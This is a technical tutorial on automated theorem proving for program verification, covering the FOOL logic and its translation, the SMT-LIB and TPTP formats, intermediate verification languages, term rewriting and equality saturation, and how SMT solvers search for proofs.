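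Formulas can also quantify over Booleans, as in ∀p:Bool. p ∨ ¬p. The proof assistant Isabelle routinely generates such formulas. One of them states, for every Boolean p, that a list contains "if p then x else y" exactly when it contains x if p is true and y if p is false.

A logic puzzle shows how formulas can be used as arguments to a function. On an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, Zoey says that Mel is a knave, and Mel says that neither of them is a knave. The function "says" takes a person and a Boolean, so a single axiom can state that if a knight says s, then s is true. Vampire's output shows that Zoey is a knight and Mel is a knave. Earlier versions in the standard problem library used higher-order logic.

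### Translating FOOL into ordinary first-order logic

An existing prover can handle FOOL after a translation that replaces each new construct:

- A Boolean variable p used as a formula becomes the equation p = true.
- A formula used as an argument becomes a new function symbol with a definition. For limit(v, d, v > 50), the translation writes limit(v, d, g(v)) and adds the axiom v > 50 ⇔ g(v) = true, where ⇔ means "exactly when".
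- A conditional expression also becomes a new symbol, with one axiom for each branch.
- A "let" becomes a new symbol with its definition as an axiom.

Suppose the limiter's definition is limit(v, d, p) = if p ∧ v + d > 100 then 100 else v + d, for all v, d and p. The translation turns it into limit(v, d, p) = h(v, d, p) and adds two axioms:

- (p = true ∧ v + d > 100) ⇒ h(v, d, p) = 100
- ¬(p = true ∧ v + d > 100) ⇒ h(v, d, p) = v + d

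Ordinary first-order logic does not require a Boolean type to have exactly two values. The translation therefore adds axioms stating that true ≠ false and that every Boolean is true or false. With these axioms, an interpretation makes the original formula true exactly when it can be extended to one that makes the translation true. Kotelnikov and colleagues proved this but did not claim that the translation is efficient.

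### The axiom that slows the prover down

The inefficient part is the innocent-looking axiom x = true ∨ x = false. A superposition prover works with clauses, which are "or" combinations of simple formulas and their negations, and it uses the equations in one clause to replace terms in another. It can apply this axiom to a second copy of itself, y = true ∨ y = false. Using x = true to replace "true" by x in the second copy gives

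x = y ∨ x = false ∨ y = false.

The new clause is correct, since two Booleans that are both not false must be equal. But x = y is an equation between two variables, so it matches every Boolean term in every clause, and the search soon fills with useless consequences.

Superposition provers rank terms by an ordering and avoid replacing a term by a larger one. Kotelnikov and colleagues chose an ordering in which true and false are the smallest Boolean terms, which rules out applying the axiom to itself. The only useful step left is to take a clause C that contains a Boolean term s and consider the two possible values of s. They made this step an inference rule and deleted the axiom:

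from C[s], derive C[true] ∨ s = false.

Here s must not be a variable or either of the constants true and false. For example, the rule derives limit(60, 60, true) = 100 ∨ armed = false from limit(60, 60, armed) = 100.

A year later, *A Clausal Normal Form Translation for FOOL* (Kotelnikov, Kovács and colleagues, 2016) made the rule unnecessary as well, by translating FOOL directly into clauses that contain no equations between Booleans. For example, the translation reduces "every Boolean x satisfies x ∨ P(x)" to P(false), because the formula is always true when x is true.

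The method still requires a choice between copying and naming. Expanding a conditional inside a simple formula doubles the number of clauses, while naming it adds a symbol and two clauses. Vampire expands a few and names the rest. For "let", neither choice is always better. On 2,191 problems, substituting the definitions solved 61 that naming did not, and naming solved 45 that substitution did not.

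### The experiments with Vampire

The two implementation papers report tests of Vampire on the following problems. CVC4 is the predecessor of cvc5. Satallax and Leo-II are provers for higher-order logic.

| Problems | Number | Solved by Vampire | Solved by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems written in higher-order logic that fit into FOOL (2015) | 134 | 134 | Satallax 134, Isabelle 128, Leo-II 127 |
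| Isabelle problems about data types (2015) | 152 | 59 | Z3 57, CVC4 53 |
| Those known to be unsatisfiable (2016) | 57 | 56 | Z3 53, CVC4 53 |
| SMT-LIB problems with quantifiers and no arithmetic (2016) | 2,191 | 2,076 | CVC4 2,084, Z3 1,729 |
| Small programs with their loops unrolled (2016) | 20 | 20 | not tested |

The inference rule made a modest difference. When Vampire used the axiom instead, it still solved all 134 problems in the first set but took 7.3 seconds in total rather than 3.6, and it solved 56 of the 152 Isabelle problems rather than 59. The direct translation into clauses helped more, raising the number of SMT-LIB problems solved from 1,984 to 2,076. All these provers have changed a great deal since, so the rankings are out of date.

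Vampire still accepts the FOOL constructs. Its developers have since added higher-order logic, proofs by induction, and polymorphic types, which let one definition apply to many types.

### SMT-LIB and TPTP

Verifiers usually pass their conditions to provers in one of two languages. SMT solvers read SMT-LIB, while most superposition provers read the language of TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), a problem library. In SMT-LIB, the limiter's condition is:

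```
(set-logic QF_LIA)
(declare-const v Int)
(declare-const d Int)
(declare-const armed Bool)
(assert (and (>= v 0) (>= d 0)))
(assert (not
  (let ((r (ite (and armed (> (+ v d) 100)) 100 (+ v d))))
    (and (=> armed (<= r 100)) (>= r 0)))))
(check-sat)
```

In TPTP it is:

```
tff(v_type, type, v: $int).
tff(d_type, type, d: $int).
tff(armed_type, type, armed: $o).
tff(pre, axiom, $greatereq(v,0) & $greatereq(d,0)).
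tff(post, conjecture,
  $let(r: $int,
    r := $ite(armed & $greater($sum(v,d),100), 100, $sum(v,d)),
    (armed => $lesseq(r,100)) & $greatereq(r,0))).
```

In SMT-LIB, the verifier negates the goal and has the solver check whether the result is satisfiable. In TPTP, the verifier labels the goal a conjecture, and the prover negates it.

SMT-LIB treats formulas as terms of type Bool, as FOOL does, but its "let" can name only values, while FOOL's can also define functions with arguments. In TPTP's original typed form, the Boolean type $o could only be the result type of a predicate, so a function could not take armed as an argument. The language therefore needed two kinds of conditional and four kinds of "let", depending on where terms and formulas occurred. TXF, an extended form that TPTP now documents, adds the FOOL constructs and has only one conditional and one "let".

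Both languages have built-in integers and reals, and TPTP's *TF0* also has a type for rational numbers. An SMT-LIB file can name a logic that limits which formulas may appear, which lets a solver choose a procedure suited to the problem. QF_LIA, in the example above, stands for linear integer arithmetic without quantifiers. AUFLIA allows quantifiers and arrays of integers, but neither logic allows products of integer variables.

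According to Barrett and colleagues, Version 2.7 of SMT-LIB, released on February 5, 2025, adds polymorphic types in assertions and a way to pass functions as values. The latest edition of its reference document dates from March 27, 2026. Version 3 will be based on higher-order logic with dependent types, which can mention values, such as the type of bit strings of length n. Cesare Tinelli, one of the standard's three coordinators, wrote in March 2026 that Version 3 had no official reference yet and that he expected a first version within a few months. He was replying to Norrman (2026), *Question about the current state of SMT-LIB 3*.

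TPTP changes more often. Its maintainer, Sutcliffe, announced version 9.1.0 in July 2025 (*TPTP v9.1.0*, 2025). *TPTP v9.3.0* (Sutcliffe, 2026) lists 321 new problems in typed first-order logic among the June 2026 additions. According to TPTP, the current release is v10.0.0, dated November 8, 2026.

### Intermediate verification languages

Rust, Ada and Python all have loops and procedure calls, so writing a separate condition generator for each language would repeat much of the work. Many verifiers instead translate programs into an intermediate verification language, a small language designed for generating formulas. It usually has "assert", "assume" and a statement called "havoc", which gives a variable an arbitrary value. The weakest precondition of havoc x for Q is ∀x. Q.

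These statements can express a loop without a special rule. Run's loop becomes:

```
assert I;
havoc v, i;
assume I;
if (i < |ds|) {
  // body of the loop
  assert I;
  assume false;
}
```

The first line checks the invariant on entry. The next two put the program in an arbitrary state that satisfies the invariant. If the loop test holds, the body runs once, and "assume false" ends that path after the second "assert". Only the path on which the test fails continues to the code after the loop. Applying the earlier rules to these lines gives exactly the loop formula.

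Dafny translates its programs into **Boogie**, a language developed at Microsoft Research. Boogie normally sends its conditions to Z3. SPARK's verifier translates Ada into WhyML, the language of **Why3**, and people also write programs directly in WhyML. Why3 can send the same condition to many provers, including SMT solvers, superposition provers and proof assistants.

**Viper**, from ETH Zurich, is for programs in which several procedures or threads share memory. Each access to a memory location requires a permission, and contracts state which permissions a procedure receives and gives back. This lets a verifier conclude that a call didn't change any location whose permission the caller kept. Verifiers for Rust, Python and Go use Viper. A newer language, **HeyVL** (2023), is for programs that make random choices. Its conditions can have numerical values, such as a probability or an expected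 running time, instead of only true or false.

The choice of translation can decide whether a prover succeeds. *A FOOLish Encoding of the Next State Relations of Imperative Programs* (Kotelnikov, Kovács and Voronkov, 2018) compares three translations of the same programs. Their tool, Voogie, translates programs in a small part of Boogie's language into formulas with nested "let" expressions like those above. They proved that the formula is valid exactly when the program meets its contract. The Boogie verifier instead names the intermediate values, in a form intended for Z3. The third tool, BLT, translates Boogie programs for first-order provers.

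The researchers wrote ten textbook programs, including binary search and several sorting algorithms, each with one loop. Because Voogie does not handle loops, they replaced each loop with one to five copies of its body, which gave 50 programs. The property to prove was that the invariant still holds after the copies. With five minutes per problem, Vampire solved 36 of Voogie's translations, 25 of Boogie's and 19 of BLT's. (The running times in the paper show only 35 successes for Voogie.)

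The advantage varied from program to program. Vampire solved three of Voogie's translations of bubble sort and none of Boogie's, but for the program two-way-sort it solved all five of Boogie's and only two of Voogie's. The experiment tested only Vampire, so it doesn't show that Voogie's formulas would suit Z3 better than Boogie's. In *Automated Theorem Proving with Extensions of First-Order Logic*, Kotelnikov (2018) notes that engineers can often judge a translation only by tedious experiments with different provers and settings. He therefore recommends leaving the choice to the prover, which can try several translations in the same proof attempt.

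## Rewriting a formula into an equivalent one

Provers usually simplify a verification condition before they search for a proof, and sometimes simplification alone settles it. They simplify using rewrite rules, which are equations used in one direction to replace an expression with an equivalent one. For example, the rule true ∧ p → p, where p stands for any formula, turns "true ∧ armed" into "armed".

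### Proving the limiter's first postcondition

The limiter's first postcondition requires r ≤ 100 if armed is true. With the program's result in place of r, it becomes

armed ⇒ (if armed ∧ v + d > 100 then 100 else v + d) ≤ 100.

Eight steps reduce this formula to "true":

| Name of the rule | Rule | Formula after the step |
|---|---|---|
| use of an assumption | in p ⇒ Q, replace p inside Q by true | armed ⇒ (if true ∧ v + d > 100 then 100 else v + d) ≤ 100 |
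| identity of "and" | true ∧ p → p | armed ⇒ (if v + d > 100 then 100 else v + d) ≤ 100 |
| moving a comparison inside | (if b then s else t) ≤ u → if b then s ≤ u else t ≤ u | armed ⇒ (if v + d > 100 then 100 ≤ 100 else v + d ≤ 100) |
| reflexivity | x ≤ x → true | armed ⇒ (if v + d > 100 then true else v + d ≤ 100) |
| conditional to implication | if b then true else q → ¬b ⇒ q | armed ⇒ (¬(v + d > 100) ⇒ v + d ≤ 100) |
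| negated comparison | ¬(x > y) → x ≤ y | armed ⇒ (v + d ≤ 100 ⇒ v + d ≤ 100) |
| self-implication | p ⇒ p → true | armed ⇒ true |
| true conclusion | p ⇒ true → true | true |

Each step produces an equivalent formula, so the original is valid. If the prover records each rule it used and where it applied it, a separate program can check the steps.

The proof never uses the precondition, and its rules also hold for 8-bit integers that wrap around. Proving the second postcondition, r ≥ 0, requires another rule, that x + y ≥ 0 is true if x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. This rule is false for 8-bit integers, and the 8-bit limiter violates the postcondition.

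### Direction, termination and confluence

A rewrite rule is an equation that the prover applies only from left to right. Its left side can't be a lone variable, because that would match every term. Its right side can't contain a variable that is missing from the left, because the prover gets each variable's value by matching the left side.

A set of rules terminates if no expression can be rewritten forever. The rule x + y → y + x does not terminate, since it turns 3 + 5 into 5 + 3 and back again forever. The usual way to prove termination is to find a reduction order, a ranking of expressions in which every step leads to a smaller expression and no sequence of expressions can keep getting smaller forever.

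The ranking must still work when larger expressions replace the variables. For example, the rule x × 2 → x + x removes a multiplication when x is a single variable, but if x stands for z × z, there are two multiplications both before and after the step. *Augmenting and Synthesizing Term Rewriting Systems for Use in Compilers* (Newcomb, 2021) avoids this problem by requiring that no variable occur more often on the right side of a rule than on the left.

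Terminating rules can still give different results depending on the order of the steps. Rules are confluent if any two series of steps from the same expression can be extended to reach a common expression. If the rules terminate and are confluent, every expression has exactly one normal form, one that no rule can change. Two expressions are then equal according to the rules exactly when their normal forms are identical, so a prover can decide equality by reducing both sides to normal form and comparing them.

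### Knuth-Bendix completion

In 1970 Donald Knuth and Peter Bendix published a procedure that tries to turn a set of equations into rules with both properties. Middeldorp (2026), in *Term Rewriting*, works through an example with addition and subtraction, and the addition half is enough to show the idea. Write s(x) for x + 1 and p(x) for x − 1, so that s(0) is 1 and p(0) is −1. The starting rules are:

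1. x + 0 → x
2. x + s(y) → s(x + y)
3. s(p(x)) → x
4. p(s(x)) → x

These rules terminate, but they can't simplify s(0) + p(0), which is 1 + (−1), although the equations imply that it equals 0.

The procedure looks for expressions to which two rules apply in overlapping places. One is x + s(p(y)). Rule 3 turns it into x + y, rule 2 turns it into s(x + p(y)), and no rule brings the two results together. Such a pair of results is a critical pair. Both came from the same expression, so they must be equal, and the procedure adds a rule that connects them:

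5. s(x + p(y)) → x + y

The opposite direction would not terminate, because x + y → s(x + p(y)) applies to its own result. Rule 5 creates a new overlap, p(s(x + p(y))), which becomes x + p(y) by rule 4 and p(x + y) by rule 5. This gives:

6. x + p(y) → p(x + y)

All other overlaps now lead to a common result. Rule 5 is now redundant because rules 6 and 3 together give the same result. The sum 1 + (−1) simplifies correctly: s(0) + p(0) → p(s(0) + 0) → p(s(0)) → 0.

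Completion fails on x + y = y + x, which doesn't terminate as a rule in either direction, and on some other equations it adds rules forever. Middeldorp proves that no finite set of terminating, confluent rules captures the equation aba = bab, which lets you exchange these two strings wherever they occur in a longer one. Yet you can still decide whether two strings are equivalent by listing all the strings you can reach from one of them, since exchanges never change the length. Superposition provers extend completion from equations to clauses, so they too rely on an ordering of terms.

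### Congruence closure

Equations without variables are easier, and a procedure called congruence closure always decides whether one follows from others. Suppose a program calls an unknown function f, and the prover knows that f³(a) = a and f⁵(a) = a, where f³(a) is short for f(f(f(a))). The procedure starts with the six terms a, f(a), …, f⁵(a), each in a class of its own, and merges classes as it finds equalities:

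1. The first equation merges f³(a) with a. Equal arguments give equal results, so f⁴(a) joins f(a), and f⁵(a) joins f²(a).
2. The second equation merges f⁵(a) with a, so a, f²(a), f³(a) and f⁵(a) are now all in one class.
3. Since a and f²(a) are equal, f(a) and f³(a) are equal too, and f(a) joins the class.

Therefore f(a) = a. The procedure creates no new terms, and six classes can be merged at most five times, so it must stop. SMT solvers use it to reason about functions that are assumed only to give equal results for equal arguments.

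### E-graphs and equality saturation

Provers store classes of equivalent expressions in an e-graph, a data structure that Greg Nelson introduced in 1980. *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte* (Pal, Saiki and colleagues, 2026) defines an e-graph as a set of e-classes, each containing equivalent e-nodes. An e-node is a function symbol applied to e-classes rather than to single expressions. An e-node whose only argument is a class of three expressions therefore represents three larger expressions.

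Equality saturation applies rewrite rules to an e-graph without discarding anything. Consider the expression (a × 2) / 2 and two rules:

- **Shift:** x × 2 → x << 1, where << 1 moves the binary digits one place to the left.
- **Cancel:** (x × y) / y → x, if y ≠ 0.

An ordinary rewriter that applies the shift rule first gets (a << 1) / 2. The multiplication is gone, so the cancel rule no longer matches and the rewriter is stuck. Equality saturation avoids this:

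1. The e-graph starts with four classes: {a}, {2}, {a × 2} and {(a × 2) / 2}.
2. The shift rule adds a << 1 to the class of a × 2, and the number 1 gets a class of its own.
3. The cancel rule still matches, because a × 2 is still there. It merges the class of (a × 2) / 2 with the class of a.
4. Neither rule can add anything more, so the e-graph has saturated. The simplest expression in the merged class is a.

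Completion would also solve this case by adding the rule (x << 1) / 2 → x, but it may not finish with many rules.

The same problem occurs with Boolean functions. *Pudding* (2026), which describes a compiler for computing inside memory chips, gives an example with MAJ, which returns the majority value of its three Boolean inputs. In MAJ(a, b, MAJ(a, c, c)), the inner part equals c, so the best result is MAJ(a, b, c). A rewriter that first regroups the expression as MAJ(a, c, MAJ(a, b, c)) misses this simplification because c no longer appears twice in the same MAJ.

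### The same rule for machine integers

The cancel rule holds for mathematical integers but not for signed 8-bit ones. If a = 64, then a × 2 is 128, which wraps around to −128, and −128 / 2 is −64. With y = 2, the rule gives the right result for the 128 values of a from −64 to 63 and the wrong result for the other 128. The shift rule holds for both kinds of integer.

In an e-graph, a wrong merge can cause others. If 64 and −64 are in the same equivalence class, then so are 64 > 0 and −64 > 0. The first is true and the second is false, so true equals false and the prover can prove anything.

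### Rules with conditions

The cancel rule applies only if y ≠ 0, so the engine must check this. One way is to attach facts to each e-class, such as an interval that contains its value. The interval for the class of 2 excludes 0, so the engine can apply the rule when y is 2.

Merging classes can sharpen these facts. *Optimism in Equality Saturation* (Arbore, Cheung and Willsey, 2026) gives an example with real numbers x between 0 and 1 and y between 1 and 2. Interval arithmetic places (x − y)/(x + y) between −2 and 0, and 2x/(x + y) − 1 between −1 and 1. The two expressions are equal, so once a rule merges them, their common value must lie in both intervals, which means between −1 and 0.

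A rewrite rule whose condition is too weak can make the e-graph inconsistent. Suppose the rule x/x → 1 checks only that the divisor is not literally 0. It then turns (x − x)/(x − x) into 1, while other rules turn the same expression into 0/(x − x) and then into 0. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewrite System Showdown*, point out that this rule is harmless in a search that replaces one expression by another, because an optimizer may give an undefined expression any value. An e-graph doesn't keep the direction of a rule, so 0 and 1 become equal in it. The researchers copied the e-graph after each round and returned to the last copy when they detected a contradiction.

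Programs with loops cause a different difficulty. Applying the rule 1 × x → x to 1 × 5 produces a class b that contains both 5 and 1 × b. One of the programs in this e-graph is therefore b = 1 × b, which refers only to itself and can never produce a value. Precise analyses of loops start by assuming that a variable has no possible values, then add values as they find them. Applied directly to this e-graph, such an analysis finds no value for b in b = 1 × b and wrongly concludes that b has none. Arbore and colleagues developed an algorithm that ignores these ill-formed programs and proved that its results are correct. Their prototype fully optimized example programs that the compilers gcc and clang could not.

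### E-matching and extraction

A procedure called E-matching finds the places where a rule applies. For the pattern (x × y) / y, it goes through the division nodes, looks for a multiplication in the class of the first argument, and checks that the multiplication's second factor is in the same class as the divisor. It can therefore find matches that don't appear in the program as written. If the program contains (a << 1) / 2 and the e-graph has already merged a << 1 with a × 2, the cancel rule matches.

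SMT solvers also use E-matching to choose values for quantified variables. Given ∀x. f(x) < f(g(x)), a solver may look for terms of the form f(x) and add a copy of the formula for each. From f(a) it derives f(a) < f(g(a)), which contains the new term f(g(a)). That term matches too, and the process repeats without end. *REST* (Grannan, Vazou and colleagues, 2022) warns that E-matching can run forever or miss a proof, and that users may find it hard to work out why.

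When the rewriting stops, an optimizer has to choose one expression from the e-graph, a step called extraction. It chooses using a cost function, such as the number of symbols. Counting symbols ranks a above (a × 2) / 2 but ranks a × 2 and a << 1 equally, so a compiler would give multiplication a higher weight than shifting. A prover doesn't need extraction because it only checks whether the formula is in the same class as "true", or whether two expressions, or even two whole programs, are in the same class.

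### Why saturation often has to be cut off

Pal and colleagues note that e-graphs rarely saturate in practice. Two ordinary rules, x + y = y + x and (x + y) + z = x + (y + z), are much of the reason. Rosin, Ullrich and Hack (2026), in *Associativity and Commutativity in Equality Saturation*, calculated that under these rules the e-graph for a sum of n different variables needs 2ⁿ − 1 classes, one for each non-empty subset of the variables, and 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + n + 1 nodes.

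| Variables | Ways to write the sum | E-classes | E-nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 7 | 15 |
| 10 | 17,643,225,600 | 1,023 | 57,012 |
| 20 | about 4.3 × 10²⁷ | 1,048,575 | 3,484,687,270 |

The compression is remarkable, but for 20 variables it still leaves about 3.5 billion nodes.

Some e-graphs never saturate. For example, an e-graph that starts with a · 0 grows forever under the rule x · 0 = 0 and the associative law. The first rule puts a · 0 in the same class as 0, so the e-graph also represents a · (a · 0). The associative law then adds (a · a) · 0, which contains the new product a · a, and each further round adds a longer product.

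Engines therefore stop after a set time, number of rounds or number of nodes. The equalities found by then are correct if the rules are correct. But two expressions in different classes may still be equal, because the engine may have stopped too early or the rules may be too weak.

Rosin and colleagues propose storing a sum as a collection of its terms, without order or brackets. The number of nodes for a sum of n different variables then grows only in proportion to n, and a · 0 saturates immediately. However, the method can miss matches. For example, it doesn't match a + b + −(a + b) with the form x + (−x), because x would have to stand for two stored terms at once. For a sum inside a function that distributes over addition, the e-graph still grows exponentially.

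### Equality saturation and stochastic search

E-graphs use a lot of memory. Hong and colleagues compared equality saturation with stochastic search, a simpler method that keeps only one expression at a time. At each step, stochastic search picks a random rewrite, favouring those that lower a cost function, and it restarts when it gets stuck. Both methods had ten seconds per problem, or three for the last set in the table. That set came from the compiler for Halide, an image-processing language. The compiler has to prove many inequalities about array bounds.

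| Benchmark | Size | Equality saturation | Stochastic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best order for multiplying a chain of matrices | 10 to 1,000 matrices | close to the optimum up to about 300 matrices, then worse | within 0.3% of the optimum |
| Trigonometric simplification | 35 exercises | 26 solved | 26 solved |
| Indefinite integrals | 10 exercises | 7 solved | 8 solved |
| Shortening 3D design programs | a public collection of designs | better on some, usually by a larger margin | better on others, usually by a small margin |
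| Halide inequalities | 5,786 | 2,659 solved | 2,482 solved |

Equality saturation solved 361 of the Halide inequalities that stochastic search did not, and stochastic search solved 184 that equality saturation did not. Both methods failed on 2,943 others, partly because the rules were weak.

The comparison favored stochastic search, which ran on 128 threads while equality saturation ran on one. Hong and colleagues consider this fair because independent random searches are easy to run in parallel and equality saturation is not. That is reasonable for someone with a large server, but the results don't show that stochastic search would match equality saturation given equal computing time. On the trigonometry exercises, stochastic search solved significantly more problems as the number of threads rose to 16.

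The design programs show where an e-graph helps most. Suppose an expression has N arguments, all equal to a, and a useful rule applies only after every a has become b. An e-graph merges a and b once, which changes all the arguments together. A random search needs about 2ᴺ steps on average, because the cost doesn't fall until the last argument has changed.

### Rewriting in solvers, compilers and proof assistants

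SMT solvers usually rewrite a formula before and during their search. Grannan and colleagues point out that verifiers built on these solvers typically can't add their own rules to the simplifier, so it can't use a lemma the user has already proved as a rewrite rule.

Rewriting alone can be a good choice when speed matters. The Halide compiler calls its simplifier thousands of times per compilation. The simplifier keeps one expression rather than an e-graph, tries its rules in a fixed order, and never backtracks. Newcomb compared it with Z3 on 4,304 expressions from realistic compilations. Z3 proved 1,125 of them in 7 minutes 29 seconds, and Halide's simplifier proved 885 in 2 seconds. The simplifier also gives the same answer on every computer, whereas the result from a solver with a time limit can depend on the machine's speed.

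Users of proof assistants can choose which rewrite rules to apply. Lean's "simp" tactic rewrites a goal with lemmas that library authors have marked for simplification, along with any that the user adds. The newer "grind" tactic works more like an SMT solver, combining congruence closure and E-matching with case splits and procedures for arithmetic.

A fixed reduction order can block a step that a proof needs. For sets s and t with no common elements, one proof that (s ∪ t) ∩ s = s starts by distributing the intersection, which gives (s ∩ s) ∪ (t ∩ s). This simplifies to s ∪ ∅ and then to s. Other proofs need to distribute unions over intersections. A rewriter that always allows both steps can alternate between them forever, and an order that permits one may forbid the other.

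REST, which Grannan and colleagues added to Liquid Haskell, allows a rewriting step if at least one order in a family of orders permits the entire series of steps so far. It also allows steps between expressions of equal rank, such as s ∪ t and t ∪ s, if only finitely many expressions share that rank. Rewriting then always terminates, and the tool can apply many lemmas that users previously had to apply by hand.

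### Finding wrong rules in Halide

People write most rewrite rules by hand, and they make mistakes. The best-known study, *Verifying and improving Halide's term rewriting system with program synthesis* (Newcomb, Adams and colleagues, 2020), examined the almost one thousand rules in Halide's simplifier. The rules had been in production for over a year, and Halide's developers had reviewed them and tested them on random inputs.

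The researchers translated each rule into an SMT problem and had Z3 look for values that make the two sides differ. Z3 couldn't settle 123 rules, nearly all of which involved division or remainders, so the researchers proved those by hand in Coq, now called Rocq. They found four wrong rules. With particular constants filled in, one of them is

((x + 2) / 3) × 3 − x → x mod 3.

The left side rounds x up to a multiple of 3 and subtracts x, which gives the distance up to the next multiple, while the right side gives the distance down to the previous one. For x = −5, the left side is 2 and the right side is 1. The correct right side is (−x) mod 3. The two sides differ for every x that is not a multiple of 3, so random tests should have caught the mistake easily. Presumably they seldom produced suitable constants, since the rule applies only when the added constant is one less than the divisor.

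To prove termination, the researchers combined 13 orders into one, using each later order only to break ties in the earlier ones. Eight rules didn't fit the combined order and could have caused endless loops. Halide's developers can now add any rule that respects this order without checking it against all the other rules. The proof's one weak point is that a few rules terminate only because the simplifier tries another rule first.

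The verification was especially useful when Halide changed the meaning of division by zero from undefined to 0. The rule (x / y) × y + (x mod y) → x had been correct, but for y = 0 its left side was now 0. Existing tests didn't help because they were designed to avoid dividing by zero. Rerunning the verification revealed 44 wrong rules, 42 caused by the change and two introduced by a later patch.

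### Inferring rules automatically

A program can also find the rules itself. Ruler, which Nandi, Willsey and colleagues (2021), in *Rewrite Rule Inference Using Equality Saturation*, introduced, works in three stages:

1. It generates all expressions up to a certain size and evaluates each on the same sample inputs.
2. It treats two expressions with identical results as a candidate rule.
3. It checks the candidates, for example with an SMT solver, and keeps only those that don't follow from rules it already has.

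For example, with signed 8-bit integers, (a × 2) / 2 and a agree on the samples −7, 0, 1 and 5, so only the check rules out the pair. Ruler uses equality saturation to merge expressions that are equal under its existing rules, which leaves far fewer candidates. Its rule sets were 5.8 times smaller than those of a similar tool built on the solver CVC4, with no loss of proving power, and it produced them 25 times faster.

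The number of expressions grows exponentially with their size, so Ruler finds only short rules. In practice, it cannot find the useful rule that replaces a / a with "if a ≠ 0 then 1 else a / a", because there are more than three million expressions up to that size. Pal and colleagues developed Enumo, a language in which users describe the shape of promising expressions. To find this rule, a short Enumo program takes the candidates that failed the check and adds a test for division by zero to each.

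In a study based on Halide, the rules Enumo found could derive 90% of the handwritten ones. For the 3D design programs, its rules shrank the benchmarks by 87% on average, compared with 90% for rules written by experts. Pal and colleagues also used language models to propose rules and expressions, and found that the models and the guided search complemented each other. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) applies rule inference to the computation graphs of large neural networks to show that two implementations of a model compute the same function.

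## Running a prover and reading its answer

If simplification doesn't settle a verification condition, the prover has to search for a proof. In an SMT solver, a search engine treats simple formulas such as v + d > 100 as Boolean variables and assigns them truth values. Separate procedures for integers, arrays and other types then check whether the formulas can all have those values at the same time.

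### Tracing an SMT solver on the limiter

The negation of the limiter's first postcondition is armed ∧ r > 100. The program and the negated postcondition give five clauses:

| Clause | Formula | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| A | ¬armed ∨ ¬(v + d > 100) ∨ r = 100 | program |
| B | armed ∨ r = v + d | program |
| C | v + d > 100 ∨ r = v + d | program |
| D | armed | negated postcondition |
| E | r > 100 | negated postcondition |

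The solver has to make every clause true. One possible run is:

1. Clauses D and E force armed and r > 100 to be true. That also satisfies B, but A and C leave a choice.
2. The solver guesses that v + d > 100 is true. Clause A now forces r = 100.
3. The arithmetic procedure receives v + d > 100, r = 100 and r > 100. It reports a conflict between r = 100 and r > 100.
4. The solver learns a new clause, ¬(r = 100) ∨ ¬(r > 100), and withdraws its guess.
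5. Because r > 100 is still true, the learned clause makes r = 100 false. Clause A then makes v + d > 100 false, and C makes r = v + d true.
6. The arithmetic procedure receives v + d ≤ 100, r = v + d and r > 100, which also conflict. The solver has no guess left to withdraw, so it reports "unsatisfiable", which proves the postcondition.

Learned clauses are a large part of why SMT solvers are fast. If the program had 20 more conditionals, there would be about a million combinations of their test outcomes, and the clause from step 4 would rule out r = 100 together with r > 100 in all of them. It applies to every combination because the arithmetic procedure returned only the two formulas that conflict. If it had returned all three, the clause would apply only when v + d > 100.

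### How solvers handle integers

For linear arithmetic, most solvers start with the simplex method, which finds out whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution in the real numbers. Suppose the search engine has chosen v ≤ 60, d ≤ 30 and v + d ≥ 101. The method gives the sum a name, s, and adjusts the values until they fit or cannot move:

1. It starts with v = 0, d = 0 and s = 0, but s must be at least 101.
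2. It raises v to 101, which makes s = 101 but puts v above 60.
3. It lowers v to 60 and raises d to 41, which keeps s at 101 but puts d above 30.
4. To lower d, it would have to raise v or lower s, and both are at their limits. The three inequalities therefore conflict.

If simplex finds that the inequalities have no real solution, they have no integer solution either, and the solver is done. The solver is also done if simplex finds an integer solution. If simplex finds a fractional value, such as x = ½, the solver can branch, which means trying x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1 separately.

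Branching alone may never end. For 2x − 2y = 1, simplex finds x = ½ and y = 0. With x ≤ 0, it finds x = 0 and y = −½, so the solver branches on y. The case y ≥ 0 is impossible, but y ≤ −1 gives x = −½, and then x ≤ −1 gives y = −1½, and so on. The case x ≥ 1 leads to a similar sequence in the other direction. If the program restricts x and y to values from 0 to 1,000, the search ends after about 2,000 branchings.

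A quick divisibility test shows that the equation has no integer solution. A linear equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution exactly when the greatest common divisor of the coefficients divides the constant. Here the greatest common divisor is 2, which does not divide 1.

Solvers also add cuts, which are inequalities that every integer solution satisfies but the current fractional solution does not. For example, 2v + 2d ≤ 201 implies v + d ≤ 100½, and since v + d is a whole number, it is at most 100. Cuts would also show that 2x − 2y = 1 has no integer solution, since x − y would have to be at most 0 and at least 1.

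These methods are for mathematical integers. For the 8-bit limiter, a solver typically turns each bit into a Boolean variable and describes addition with formulas for the bits and carries. The search engine can then find v = d = 100 without an arithmetic procedure. Multiplying 64-bit numbers produces much larger formulas, and solving them is often slow.

### Combining procedures for different types

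Suppose a program runs a[i] := 5 and then reads a[j], where i ≤ j and j < i + 1. The value it reads is 5, but neither the integer procedure nor the array procedure can prove this alone. The integer procedure can derive i = j from the two inequalities and pass this equation to the array procedure, which can then prove that the program reads the element it just wrote. Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen published this method of exchanging equalities in 1979.

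Sometimes the integer procedure can derive only that one of several equations holds. For example, if x is an integer and 1 ≤ x ≤ 2, then x = 1 or x = 2. Suppose the solver also has f(x) ≠ f(1) and f(x) ≠ f(2) for an unknown function f. It must then try both equations, and congruence closure refutes each. If x were a real number, all these formulas could be true together, for example with x = 1½.

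The method is complete for types with infinitely many values if the procedures share no symbols except equality. Types with finitely many values, such as machine integers, need additional checks, because a formula is unsatisfiable if it requires more distinct values than the type has.

### Quantifiers in SMT solvers

The program Run requires every increase in its list to be non-negative:

∀i:Int. (0 ≤ i < |ds| ⇒ ds[i] ≥ 0).

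An SMT solver usually chooses instances of this formula by E-matching, which searches for terms that match a pattern called a trigger. Here the trigger is ds[i]. When the solver checks the call to Limit in the loop, the negated goal contains ds[k] < 0, where k is the current value of the counter. The term ds[k] matches the trigger, so the solver adds the instance with i = k, and the arithmetic procedure finds the conflict.

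E-matching only finds instances that match terms the solver already has. If the solver runs out of matches without finding a contradiction, an instance it did not try might still produce one, so it reports "unknown" rather than "satisfiable".

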